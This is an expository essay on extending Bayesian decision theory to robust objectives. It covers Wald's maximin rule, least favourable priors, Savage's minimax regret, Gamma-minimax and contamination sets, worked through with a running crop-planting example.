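# Extending Bayesian decision theory to robust and worst-case objectives

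## Choosing with one probability distribution, and what it cannot state

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to choose when the outcome depends on something unknown. An agent who follows it puts one probability distribution over the unknown, gives every outcome a number called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Since the 1940s statisticians, economists and control engineers, and later computer scientists, have also wanted options that guarantee a payoff under every distribution in some set, or in the worst case. These objectives are called *robust*. Some proposals for handling them fit within the Bayesian framework and others fall outside it, and telling them apart requires a fairly exact description of the framework.

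### The parts of a decision problem

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), introduces the vocabulary with an omelette. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, possibly rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The *states* are the possible descriptions of what the cook is unsure about, here a good egg or a rotten one. The *consequences* are what the cook ends up with, such as a six-egg omelette, or no omelette and five wasted eggs. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The same definitions apply if the cook also doesn't know whether one bad egg spoils an omelette. Each state then also specifies whether it does, which makes four states instead of two.

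The *designer* of the problem is whoever lists the states, the acts and the payoffs. The designer may be the agent who acts, as the cook is, or someone else.

In a smaller example that makes the arithmetic easier, a farmer must plant one of two crops before knowing whether the year will be wet or dry.

| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Crop A | 10 | 0 |
| Crop B | 2 | 6 |

Let p be the probability of a dry year. Crop A has an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) + 0p = 10 − 10p, and crop B has 2(1 − p) + 6p = 2 + 4p. The two are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Given these payoffs, a Bayesian farmer's choice depends only on p. The farmer plants A if p is below 4/7 and B if it is above, and is indifferent if p is exactly 4/7.

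### Why the average?

The entries in the table are utilities, not tonnes or dollars, and the differences between them are meaningful. The 6 for crop B in a dry year means that the farmer values that harvest as much as a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome in the table and a 40% chance of the worst. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility for some utility function exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. As Steele and Stefánsson explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory*, the preferences must rank every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, respond smoothly to changes in the odds, and not depend on whatever two lotteries have in common.

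The farmer, however, has no lottery with printed odds, only weather. Savage's theorem covers that case. It starts from preferences among acts and derives both a utility function u and a unique probability distribution P, such that the agent ranks each act f by

$$U(f)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)).$$

The probabilities are derived from a person's choices. If someone would rather bet on a dry year than on a wet one for the same prize, that preference means they consider the dry year more probable.

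The case for choosing with one probability distribution depends mostly on what Savage called the sure-thing principle. Suppose a businessman is considering buying a property before an election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys without waiting for the result. Formally, if two acts have the same consequences when some event does not occur, the choice between them may depend only on their consequences when it does.

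Some people's preferences don't fit the axioms. In a puzzle that Maurice Allais published in 1953, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with 33 chances in 100 of $2,500, 66 of $2,400 and one of nothing. When 66 chances of $2,400 are removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Maximizing expected utility can't produce both choices, whatever the utility function, yet Steele and Stefánsson note that many people see nothing irrational in making them. So the argument for averaging applies only to an agent who accepts the axioms, and robust criteria mostly come from people who would give one of them up.

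### Planning before the data, choosing after them

Now suppose a forecast arrives before planting and is right 80% of the time in wet and dry years alike. The farmer now chooses a *decision rule*, a plan that assigns an act to every possible observation. With two forecasts and two crops, there are four rules. The last column below uses p = 1/2 as the *prior*, the farmer's distribution before the forecast.

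| Decision rule | Expected payoff in a wet year | Expected payoff in a dry year | Average at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A after "wet", B after "dry" | 8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| B after "wet", A after "dry" | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Following the forecast is the *Bayes rule* for this prior, meaning the decision rule with the highest expected payoff under it. This is different from Bayes' theorem, the formula for updating probabilities.

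The farmer could also wait for the forecast before choosing a crop. After a forecast of "dry", Bayes' theorem turns the prior of 0.5 into a *posterior* of 0.8, and crop B is then worth 5.2 against 2 for A. After "wet", the posterior is 0.2, and A is worth 8 against 2.8 for B. Each forecast comes up half the time, so the expected value is the average of 5.2 and 8, which is again 6.6. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, call the comparison of whole rules the normal form of analysis and the act-by-act method the extensive form, and treat them as giving the same answer.

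The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Write θ for the state, z for the observation, δ for the decision rule, π for the prior and P(z | θ) for the chance of the observation in each state. Then

$$\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\sum_z P(z\mid\theta)\,u(\delta(z),\theta)=\sum_z m(z)\sum_\theta \pi(\theta\mid z)\,u(\delta(z),\theta),$$

where m(z) is the overall probability of seeing z. The left side is the value of the plan as the farmer sees it beforehand. On the right, the act δ(z) appears only in the term for its own z, so the way to make the sum as large as possible is to make each term as large as possible, and that is just what an agent does who waits for z and maximises posterior expected utility.

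Hansen and Sargent point out in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that this agreement holds only if the acts open to the agent after one observation do not depend on what it would have done after another. A farmer who has to order seed for a single crop before the forecast arrives cannot follow the third rule in the table, so reasoning separately about each forecast would produce a plan that nobody can carry out. The agreement also fails for observations to which the prior gives probability zero, since they have no posterior.

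*Dynamic consistency* means that the plan that looked best before seeing the data still looks best afterwards. Lim and Park (2026) note in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that a Bayes rule for a fixed prior has this property in any decision problem. The agent therefore needs no way to bind itself to its plan, and can solve a long problem backwards from the end. The same calculation shows whether information is worth its cost. In one of Raiffa and Schlaifer's examples, an engineer can test an electronic component before deciding whether to adjust it by hand. The test result would determine whether to adjust it, but the test costs so much that testing is worth 76 and adjusting immediately is worth 82. An agent with a set of distributions instead of a single prior can lose dynamic consistency, as Grünwald and Halpern (2014) show in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*.

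Savage concluded from the equivalence that a chain of decisions is really one decision, the choice of a policy. He also admitted that nobody could plan a whole life this way, or even a picnic. People apply the theory to "small worlds" that they select from the large one, and he knew of no general criteria for selecting them.

### Reasons not to name p

The farmer's problem is trivial once p is there. The trouble is where p comes from.

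Sometimes the evidence is too thin to support a single probability distribution. Savage's axioms imply that he could determine his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, but he conceded that he could do so only roughly. He did not regard this as ordinary scientific inexactness, because the theory is a code of consistency for the person who applies it, not a set of predictions. Hansen and Sargent quote a 1957 letter to Karl Popper in which he wrote of a mathematical model of vagueness, "I despair of finding one". Choosing one distribution gets harder as the state space grows. In Lim and Park's example, an economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme may have a fair idea of what results such studies usually produce but no idea how to spread probability over every joint distribution of outcomes with and without the cash.

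Experts may also disagree. Suppose one agronomist puts p at 0.4, which favours crop A, and another puts it at 0.7, which favours crop B. Weighting them equally gives 0.55 and crop A, but a weight of 0.6 on the second agronomist gives 0.58 and crop B. The choice of crop then depends on a weight that the farmer may have no grounds for setting.

A designer may also have a definite model and know that it is wrong. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, observe that minimising expected loss presupposes a model without error, which working statisticians never have. How much the error matters depends on the decision. If a statistician fits a normal distribution to exponentially distributed data, an estimate of the mean from a large sample may still be accurate, but the estimated probability that an observation falls in a particular interval may be badly wrong.

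Last, there may be an opponent who picks the state after studying the agent's plan. Grünwald and Halpern analyse sets of distributions as a game against a bookie who picks the distribution that hurts the agent most, but they note that most agents face no such bookie and prepare for the worst because the set is all they know. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) likewise treats the adversary in scientific problems as a technical device for deriving guarantees.

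### What the designer would like to write instead

A designer with one of these worries has an objective in mind, and it usually takes one of three shapes. Let U(δ, θ) be the expected payoff of rule δ in state θ, the quantity in the middle columns of the forecast table. The most demanding objective is a guarantee over all states,

$$\max_\delta\ \min_\theta\ U(\delta,\theta),$$

which is Wald's worst-case rule and uses no probabilities over states at all. A milder one keeps a set Π of distributions that the designer will not choose among, for instance everything between the two agronomists, and asks for the best guaranteed average:

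$$\max_\delta\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\,U(\delta,\theta).$$

The remaining shape is a neighbourhood around a *reference model*, the single distribution the designer trusts most, and the designer wants protection within it. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes an experimenter who first writes down a nominal model from domain knowledge and then decides how far to trust it. The usual measure for the neighbourhood is *relative entropy*, Σ π(θ) log[π(θ)/π₀(θ)], which is zero when π equals the reference π₀ and grows as π moves away from it. A farmer whose reference probability of a dry year is p = 0.3 and who allows a relative entropy of up to 0.09 (in natural logarithms) wants protection for probabilities from about 0.12 to about 0.50.

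A Bayesian might try to express all this with a probability distribution over distributions. Savage considered this and reported an objection, which he credited to Max Woodbury, that the second layer averages out. If the farmer gives each agronomist a weight of one half, every expected payoff is the same as if both had said 0.55. Crop A then comes out ahead of crop B by 4.5 to 4.2. The payoffs if the second agronomist is right, only 3 for A and 4.8 for B, affect the comparison only through these averages. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a version of the same proposal, from critics who would give the set "soft boundaries", and answer that some boundaries are hard, as when the rules of a game make an outcome impossible.

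The other attempt is to change the utilities. Suppose the designer lowers the utility of crop A's dry-year failure from 0 to −10. The switching point falls from 4/7 to 1/3, so the farmer is more cautious. But a farmer with p = 0.2 still plants A, and the table now misstates what a failed harvest is worth. Neither attempt yields a guarantee of the form "at least this much, whichever of these distributions is right", because expected utility is calculated from a single distribution and the guarantee has to cover several.

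Proposals for stating it directly differ in three settings, and it pays to keep them apart.

A designer can leave different things uncertain. Hansen and Sargent separate *risk*, where the probabilities are known but the outcome is not, from *ambiguity*, where the agent does not know how to weight several candidate models, and from *misspecification*, where the models themselves may be flawed. Protecting against one does not protect against the others. For the farmer, a dry year with a known probability p is risk, the agronomists' disagreement is ambiguity, and a forecast whose 80% record no longer holds is misspecification.

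A single prior also cannot state what counts as worst, which could be the lowest payoff or the largest *regret*, the shortfall from the best act for the state that turns out to be true. A Bayesian with one prior doesn't have to choose between these criteria, because minimizing expected regret leads to the same act as maximizing expected payoff. Without a forecast, the farmer's expected regret is 6p for crop A and 8 − 8p for crop B, and these are equal at p = 4/7, just as the expected payoffs are. Lim and Park explain that regret is measured against the payoff of someone who knows the state, which does not depend on the rule under comparison and so drops out when there is one prior. With several priors, the expected value of this benchmark changes from one prior to the next, and the two criteria can lead to different choices.

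The last setting is how the worst case and the average combine. Wald's rule averages over the data and takes the worst case over the states. The rule for a set Π averages within each distribution and takes the worst of those averages. A designer can also let the worst case range widely but penalize departures from the reference model, and the size of the penalty then determines how cautious the agent is. Hansen and Sargent write that considering only best guesses overlooks bad possibilities that deserve some weight, while considering only bad outcomes produces extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* gives two propositions on how guarding against the worst case can lower utility. The best worst-case utility is never higher than the best utility under the nominal conditions, and the worst-case utility of any given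 decision never rises as the set of possible disturbances grows.

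## Wald's worst-case rule and its link to priors, 1939 to 1954

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the most demanding of these objectives, a guarantee over all states, in a 1939 paper. By 1945 he had recognised that this objective described a game. The basic idea is older. According to Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, the eighteenth-century mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert proposed minimising the largest error in a set of survey measurements, but admitted that he knew no general way to do it.

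Wald (1950) presents the mature theory in his book *Statistical Decision Functions*. He assumes the statistician knows only that the distribution behind the data belongs to some class. A decision rule determines how many observations to take and what to conclude from them. Its *risk* in a given state is the expected loss from wrong conclusions plus the expected cost of the observations.

A decision rule is *inadmissible* if another rule is at least as good in every state and better in some. Suppose a statistician takes nine normally distributed measurements to decide whether their true mean is above zero, and an error incurs a loss of 1 if the true mean lies outside a small margin around zero. Wald showed that using the average of the nine has lower risk than using their median whenever the true mean is outside the margin, and the same risk inside it, so the median rule is inadmissible.

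Most pairs of rules have no such order. For example, crop A yields more than crop B in a wet year but less in a dry one. A Bayesian uses a prior to rank them, but Wald thought that many problems have no prior and that, when one exists, the experimenter usually doesn't know it. In those cases he considered it reasonable to minimise the largest risk or, in terms of payoffs, to maximise the smallest expected payoff.

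### A game against Nature

Wald treated the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Nature picks the state, the experimenter picks the rule, and neither sees the other's choice. A prior corresponds to a randomised strategy for Nature. Wald admitted that Nature hardly wants to harm the experimenter, but he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did, since the experimenter doesn't know its choice. He added that the mathematics of the game was useful even to people who rejected that attitude.

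Without a forecast, crop A guarantees the farmer 0 and crop B guarantees 2, so a maximin farmer who doesn't randomise plants B. This is not an equilibrium of the game, because B does worst in a wet year, when the farmer would rather have planted A. Sniedovich points out that a planner who commits to an act and prepares for the worst doesn't need an equilibrium. But the link to priors depends on having one, and the farmer can also get a better guarantee by randomising.

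Suppose the farmer plants A with probability q. The expected payoff is 2 + 8q in a wet year and 6 − 6q in a dry one. The first rises with q and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at q = 2/7. The expected payoff is then 30/7, about 4.29, in either year, which is more than twice what B guarantees. But this guarantee covers only the expected payoff before the coin is tossed, and a farmer who then plants A in a dry year still harvests nothing.

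Randomising makes the set of available rules convex, meaning that any weighted mixture of two rules is also a rule. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, observe that the general existence of minimax strategies depends on this convexity. They also find that a coin is unnecessary when there are finitely many states and acts and the data vary continuously, because the data can supply the randomness. A farmer, for example, could choose between acts using the last digits of a thermometer reading.

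### Why the minimax rule is a Bayes rule

If Nature chooses the probability p of a dry year, the best the farmer can do on average is the larger of 10 − 10p and 2 + 4p. This is smallest at p = 4/7, the *least favourable prior*, where it equals 30/7, which is also the farmer's guarantee.

Half of the reason is simple. For any rule δ and any prior π,

$$\min_\theta U(\delta,\theta)\;\le\;\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\,U(\delta,\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\delta'}\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\,U(\delta',\theta).$$

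For any prior, a rule's worst-case payoff is at most its average payoff under that prior, and no rule has a higher average than the Bayes rule for that prior. So no rule can guarantee a higher payoff than a Bayesian with that prior expects.

The other half uses convexity. Plot each randomised rule as a point whose coordinates are its expected payoffs in the different states. For the two crops, the points form the line segment from (10, 0) to (2, 6). Let v be the best guarantee. No rule pays more than v in every state, so the set of rules doesn't touch the region where all coordinates exceed v. Both sets are convex, and a straight line (a plane or hyperplane with more states) therefore separates them. Its coefficients can't be negative, because the region above v extends without limit in every upward direction. Scaled to add up to one, they form a probability distribution π\*, and every rule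 δ satisfies

$$\sum_\theta \pi^*(\theta)\,U(\delta,\theta)\le v.$$

The minimax rule pays at least v in each state, so its average under π\* is at least v. No rule averages more than v under π\*, so the minimax rule is a Bayes rule for π\*. The prior π\* is least favourable because, by the first inequality, no prior can lower the Bayesian's expected payoff below v. For the farmer, the separating line is (3/7)x + (4/7)y = 30/7, where x is the wet-year payoff and y is the dry-year payoff. Its coefficients are the prior probabilities of a wet and a dry year. The minimax rule and the least favourable prior form a *saddle point*, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

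John von Neumann had proved that every game with finitely many strategies has a saddle point. Statistical problems usually have infinitely many states and rules, so Wald had to extend the theory, and he needed some restrictions to do so. When those restrictions don't hold, there may be no least favourable prior. For example, the sample average of normal data is a minimax estimate of an unbounded mean under squared error, but it is a Bayes rule only in the limit as the prior gets flatter.

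A Bayes rule also need not be minimax. At p = 4/7 the farmer is indifferent, so planting A, planting B and every mixture of the two are all Bayes rules, but only one of them guarantees 30/7. Under Wald's test, a Bayes rule is minimax if its largest risk over all states equals its average risk under the prior. Crop A averages 30/7 under this prior but pays 0 in a dry year, so it fails the test.

### The complete class theorem

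The same geometry applies to rules that are not minimax. Of the farmer's four rules for using the 80% forecast, planting against the forecast is inadmissible because it pays less than following it in both wet and dry years. Each of the other three is a Bayes rule for some range of priors: always A for p below 1/4, following the forecast for p between 1/4 and 16/19 (about 0.84), and always B for p above 16/19. Tossing a fair coin to choose between always A and always B is also inadmissible, and no prior makes it a Bayes rule. It pays 6 in a wet year and 3 in a dry one, while following the forecast pays 8.4 and 4.8.

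Wald called a class of rules *complete* if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside is at least as good in all states and better in at least one. His complete class theorem states that, under certain conditions, the Bayes rules for all possible priors form a complete class. Owhadi and Scovel (2018), in *Towards Machine Wald*, give the conditions for estimation problems: the possible distributions have densities, the loss is convex in the estimate, and the space of decisions is compact. Under more general conditions, Wald had to add limits of Bayes rules to the class. Lucien Le Cam later removed the compactness and density conditions and required only a weak form of continuity in the loss. His version also includes limits of Bayes rules.

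This theorem supports the Bayesian approach because a statistician who refuses to use inadmissible rules can restrict the search to rules that some Bayesian would have chosen, or to their limits. But the theorem doesn't specify the prior. The statistician need not believe it and may act on a different one in the next problem. Also, some Bayes rules are inadmissible. Someone certain of a wet year is indifferent between crop A and a crop that pays 10 if wet and 3 if dry, although the second pays more in a dry year.

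Wald discussed Bayes rules mainly because he needed them for his theorems. His 1939 paper went almost unnoticed. His colleague Jacob Wolfowitz, whom Owhadi and Scovel quote, thought this was possibly because the Bayes solutions put people off and Wald had not stressed that they were only a tool.

### Savage's regret

Leonard Savage attacked the minimax rule in his 1951 review of Wald's book. Lecture slides from cemmap, a British research centre for microeconometrics, quote him as calling the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and arguing that in some cases someone who follows it will act as if completely ignorant, however much relevant evidence they have.

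The maximin rule can make a farmer ignore a forecast that is right 99% of the time. Suppose crop A pays 10 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, while a hardy crop pays 1 in any year. Planting A after a "wet" forecast and the hardy crop after a "dry" one pays 9.91 on average in a wet year and 0.99 in a dry one. Always planting the hardy crop pays 1 in both, so a maximin farmer does that, giving up 8.91 in wet years to gain 0.01 in dry ones. Randomising doesn't help, because any chance of planting A lowers the average dry-year payoff.

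Savage suggested measuring each act by its regret instead. In the hardy-crop problem, following the forecast has an expected regret of 0.09 in a wet year and 0.01 in a dry one, while ignoring it and planting the hardy crop has a regret of 9 in a wet year. Someone who minimises the largest regret will therefore use the forecast.

With the original two crops and no forecast, the largest regret is 6 for A and 8 for B, so a farmer who doesn't randomise chooses A. A farmer who randomises, planting A with probability q, has an expected regret of 8(1 − q) if it is wet and 6q if it is dry. Choosing q = 4/7 makes these equal and lowers the largest expected regret to 24/7, about 3.43.

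| Objective | Choice without randomising | Probability of A when randomising | Expected payoff, wet | Expected payoff, dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case payoff | B | 2/7 | 30/7 | 30/7 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | A | 4/7 | 46/7 | 18/7 |

A designer who asks for the "worst case" therefore hasn't yet stated an objective. The least favourable prior doesn't help choose between the two criteria, since it is p = 4/7 under both. It is the same because in each case the prior has to make the farmer indifferent between the crops.

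### A prior that moves with the payoffs

The farmer who minimises worst-case loss or regret acts like a Bayesian with a particular prior, called the least favourable prior. Lim and Park explain that this prior is not the farmer's opinion about the weather. A Bayesian starts with a prior, but the least favourable prior is derived from the problem and depends on the criterion and on which rules are available.

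Give the farmer the 80% forecast again. The best guaranteed payoff is now 102/19, about 5.37, which the farmer secures by always planting B after "dry" and planting A with probability 10/19 after "wet". The least favourable prior has moved from 4/7 to 16/19. For minimax regret it has moved the other way, to 1/4. So with the same crops and the same forecast, one farmer acts as if a dry year had a probability of 0.84 and the other as if it had a probability of 0.25, and neither has learned anything about how common dry years are. (Updating either prior on the forecast justifies what that farmer then does, but it doesn't give the farmer's beliefs.)

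The maximin choice also depends on the payoffs. If crop A's wet-year payoff doubles to 20, the least favourable probability of a dry year in the problem without a forecast rises from 4/7 to 3/4, and the maximin farmer plants A with probability 1/6 instead of 2/7. The farmer plants A less often even though it has become more valuable, because a smaller chance of planting A is now enough to equalise the expected payoffs in wet and dry years. A Bayesian with a fixed p would never plant A less often because its payoff rose.

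### Computing a minimax rule

Wolfowitz warned that a statistician who wanted to apply Wald's book to a specific problem was "likely to be disappointed", because nobody had satisfactory general methods for finding minimax rules. Linear programming now gives an exact solution when there are finitely many states and rules, but the problem can be intractable when there are infinitely many states. One alternative then is to accept an *ε-minimax* rule, whose worst-case risk is within some tolerance ε of the lowest possible.

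Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, find one by making the two players play repeatedly. They use the Hedge algorithm, a standard method in computer science:

1. List I candidate rules and give them equal weight.
2. Find the state that is worst for the current mixture.
3. Multiply each rule's weight by exp(−η × its risk in that state), so that rules that do badly there lose weight, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
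4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and report the average of the mixtures from all the rounds.

If every risk lies between 0 and a known bound M, and ε is no larger than M, then a step size of η = ε/M² and

$$T=\left\lceil \frac{2M^2\ln I}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

rounds are enough to guarantee an ε-minimax rule.

For the two crops, loss is the shortfall from 10. An even mixture returns 6 in a wet year and 3 in a dry one, so dry is the worst state. Crop A loses 10 there and B loses 4, so A's weight shrinks. Once A's share falls below 2/7, wet becomes the worst state and the share grows again. A's average share settles near 2/7. For a tolerance of 0.5 the formula gives 555 rounds, far more work than a two-by-two table needs. The method is useful because the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules and doesn't depend on the number of states. Step 2 is the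 hard part because it requires a way to find the worst state for any mixture.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues tested the method on a problem where the lowest achievable worst-case regret is known to be 1.5. A policy maker has an estimate of a policy's effect, with standard error 1, from an experiment on another population. The true effect in that population may differ from the effect in the policy maker's own population by up to 3. They considered 501 rules of the form "adopt the policy if the estimate is at least c" and set a tolerance of 0.15. After 9,974 rounds, which took about four minutes, the resulting mixture of these rules had a worst-case regret of 1.5002.

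They also ran the algorithm from Nature's side to search for a least favourable prior, and it found one within the tolerance. But a Bayes rule for that prior, which adopts the policy whenever the estimate is zero or more, has a worst-case regret of 1.744, well outside the tolerance. As with the crops at p = 4/7, every rule is a Bayes rule under the exact least favourable prior, so the prior can't be used to choose among them. Randomising equally over the Bayes rules from all the rounds does give an ε-minimax rule.

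### Objections and axioms

Critics have continued to call minimax pessimistic since the 1951 review. In one of Sniedovich's examples, a planner chooses how well to protect a public facility from natural disasters. Minimax selects the most expensive project, at $12 million. Compared with the next level of protection, that project saves $1 million in total cost in the worst of five scenarios and costs $6 million more in each of the other four. Watson and Holmes object that the rule treats Nature as reacting to whichever act the agent picks, regardless of the evidence about the state.

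Sniedovich replies that the extra cost is an insurance premium, and that rules which do well in the worst case can be expected to cost more in ordinary ones. This is a fair defence for a designer who wants insurance, but it doesn't help one who has some evidence about the odds and wants to use it. In 1952 Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a compromise, which is to limit how far the worst case may fall short of the minimax value and, within that limit, do as well as possible under a guessed prior. A farmer who guesses p = 0.3 and insists on an expected payoff of at least 3 in any year would plant A with probability 1/2, and expect 5.1 under the guess. Another way to soften the rule is to restrict the priors that Nature may choose from.

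In 1954 Herman Chernoff objected that, under minimax regret, adding an option that isn't chosen can reverse the choice between two others. Suppose the farmer could also plant a third crop, C, that pays 0 in a wet year and 12 in a dry one. The best dry-year payoff rises from 6 to 12, so A's largest regret rises from 6 to 12, B's stays at 8, and C's is 10. The farmer therefore switches from A to B. A defender can answer that regret is by definition a comparison with what was available, so a new crop makes a new problem. The designer then has to make sure the list includes every option that counts, even those nobody would choose.

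Several people tried to settle the matter by listing conditions that any reasonable criterion should meet. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took his axioms from an early discussion paper by Chernoff, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). Hurwicz's criterion gives weight α to an act's best payoff and 1 − α to its worst, and it favours crop A when α is above 1/3. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) compared the main criteria by their axioms. Each criterion violates at least one condition that seems reasonable. The crop table is enough to show three of these violations, without randomising. "Equal probabilities" is the old rule of treating all states as equally likely.

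| Change to the crop table | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | A |
| Either crop earns an extra 5 in a dry year | A | A | A |
| "Dry" becomes two states with the same payoffs | B | B | A |
| Crop C becomes available | C, with A still ahead of B | B | B |

A dry-year subsidy that the farmer receives whichever crop is planted shouldn't affect the choice, but it changes the maximin choice. Dividing dry years into finer categories changes the choice under equal probabilities. Chernoff found that no criterion met all his requirements, and that when he dropped one, only equal probabilities met the rest. Two decades later, Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, listed eight properties and found that no commonly used criterion had them all. An iterated form of minimax regret did, but only for problems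 that met further conditions.

A Bayesian with a fixed p passes all three tests in the table, since splitting the dry state divides p between the two halves. But the Bayesian gives up symmetry, the condition that relabelling the states must make no difference. The economist Eric Maskin groups symmetry with the conditions meant to capture ignorance, rather than those that are merely reasonable. So whether Milnor's list counts against Bayesians depends on whether the agent really is ignorant. For example, someone who thinks dry years are rarer than wet ones has no reason to accept symmetry.

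Savage's 1954 axioms, which lead to a single prior, exclude that kind of ignorance. Maximin violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose there is a third state, a flood, in which both crops pay the same. If both pay 10, a maximin farmer strictly prefers B. If both pay 0, each crop's worst payoff is 0 and the farmer is indifferent, even though the crops differ only in years without a flood. Minimax regret avoids this problem because neither crop causes any regret in a flood. However, it violates another axiom, which requires one fixed ranking of all acts, because its ranking of A and B depends on whether C is available.

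## Sets of priors in statistics, 1950 to 2004

The farmer whose two agronomists put the probability p of a dry year at 0.4 and 0.7 has some information about p but isn't sure of its value. Augustin (2003), in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, reports a complaint that Wald's rule treats such partial knowledge as complete ignorance, while Bayesian theory treats it as complete knowledge of the probabilities. In the early 1950s statisticians found a criterion that includes both approaches as extreme cases.

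### Gamma-minimax

Herbert Robbins proposed the criterion in 1951. Good (1992), in *Rational Decisions*, the reprint of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September of that year, also generalises Wald's theory. The objective is the best guaranteed average over a set Π of priors. A rule's *lower expectation* is its smallest expected payoff over the set, and a *Gamma-minimax* rule has the highest lower expectation. (Statisticians usually call the set Γ and count losses instead of payoffs, hence the name.)

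If Π has one member, the criterion gives the Bayes rule for that prior. If Π contains every prior, it includes those that put all the probability on one state, so the minimum is the payoff in the worst state and the criterion gives Wald's rule. In the tutorial *Γ-Minimax*, Vidakovic (2000) recommends sets between these extremes to statisticians who have prior information but can't express it as one distribution.

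Suppose the farmer allows every p from 0.4 to 0.7. Over that range, crop A's expected payoff falls from 6 to 3, and crop B's rises from 3.6 to 4.8. A therefore guarantees an expected payoff of 3 and B guarantees 3.6, so a farmer who doesn't randomise plants B. A Bayesian at the midpoint, 0.55, would plant A, because its expected payoff is 4.5 and B's is 4.2. The choices differ because A depends more on the weather. Moving p from the midpoint to each crop's worst case lowers A's expected payoff by 1.5 and B's by only 0.6.

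This comparison uses p = 0.7 for A and p = 0.4 for B, although p can't be both. Augustin proves that Gamma-minimax is Wald's rule applied to a different problem, one in which the states are the priors in the set. It therefore has the strengths and weaknesses of minimax, and randomising helps here too. Wald's mixture, with a 2/7 chance of A, is still the best choice, so the agronomists' advice makes no difference to a farmer who randomises. It would have made a difference if they had ruled out 4/7, the least favourable prior. If they had put p between 0.2 and 0.5, for example, crop A alone would guarantee 5, and no mixture would do better.

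A more awkward objection is that a designer who could not settle on a single value of p must now choose both ends of a range. If the lower end stays at 0.4, the choice between the crops, without randomising, switches from A to B when the upper end passes 0.64. A farmer who is unsure of p is probably also unsure whether the upper end is above or below 0.64.

### A floor under the worst case

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed the compromise already described, which maximises expected payoff under a guessed prior subject to a floor c on the payoff in every state. It turns out to be Gamma-minimax with a particular set of priors. Call the guess π₀ and mix it with an arbitrary distribution q:

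$$\pi=(1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0+\varepsilon\,q .$$

The set of all such mixtures, for a fixed ε between 0 and 1, is a *contamination set*. One way to read it is that the guess is sound with probability 1 − ε, and that otherwise anything may happen. For any rule, the first part of the mixture contributes a fixed amount to the expected payoff. The second part does the most harm when q puts all its probability on the rule's worst state. So the rule's lower expectation is

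$$\underline{E}(\delta)=(1-\varepsilon)\sum_\theta \pi_0(\theta)\,U(\delta,\theta)+\varepsilon\,\min_\theta U(\delta,\theta).$$

If the guess is p = 1/2, crop A yields 5 on average and 0 at worst, so its value is 5 − 5ε. Crop B yields 4 on average and 2 at worst, so its value is 4 − 2ε. Crop B becomes the better choice when ε exceeds 1/3.

| ε | Values of p in the set | Guarantee of A | Guarantee of B |
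|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 only | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agronomists' interval is a contamination set too, though its reference is not the midpoint. Mixing p = 4/7 with ε = 0.3 gives exactly the range from 0.4 to 0.7. At 4/7 the two crops tie, so B's lead of 0.6 comes entirely from the last term, 0.3 times its worst payoff of 2. (With two states every interval can arise this way, but with three or more states many sets can't.)

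Suppose a rule maximises the contaminated value for some ε below 1. Any rule with an equal or better worst case and a higher average under the guess would have a higher contaminated value, so no such rule exists. The maximising rule therefore also solves Hodges and Lehmann's problem, with the floor set at its own worst payoff.

The reverse direction needs randomisation. Plot each rule by its worst payoff and its average under the guess. Mixing two rules mixes their averages exactly and gives a worst payoff at least as good as the mixture of their worst payoffs, so the frontier of what is attainable bends outward. For any floor below the best possible guarantee, a straight line therefore touches the frontier at the solution. If raising the floor by one unit costs λ units of average there, the solution maximises the average plus λ times the worst payoff. Dividing by 1 + λ gives the contaminated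 value, with

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

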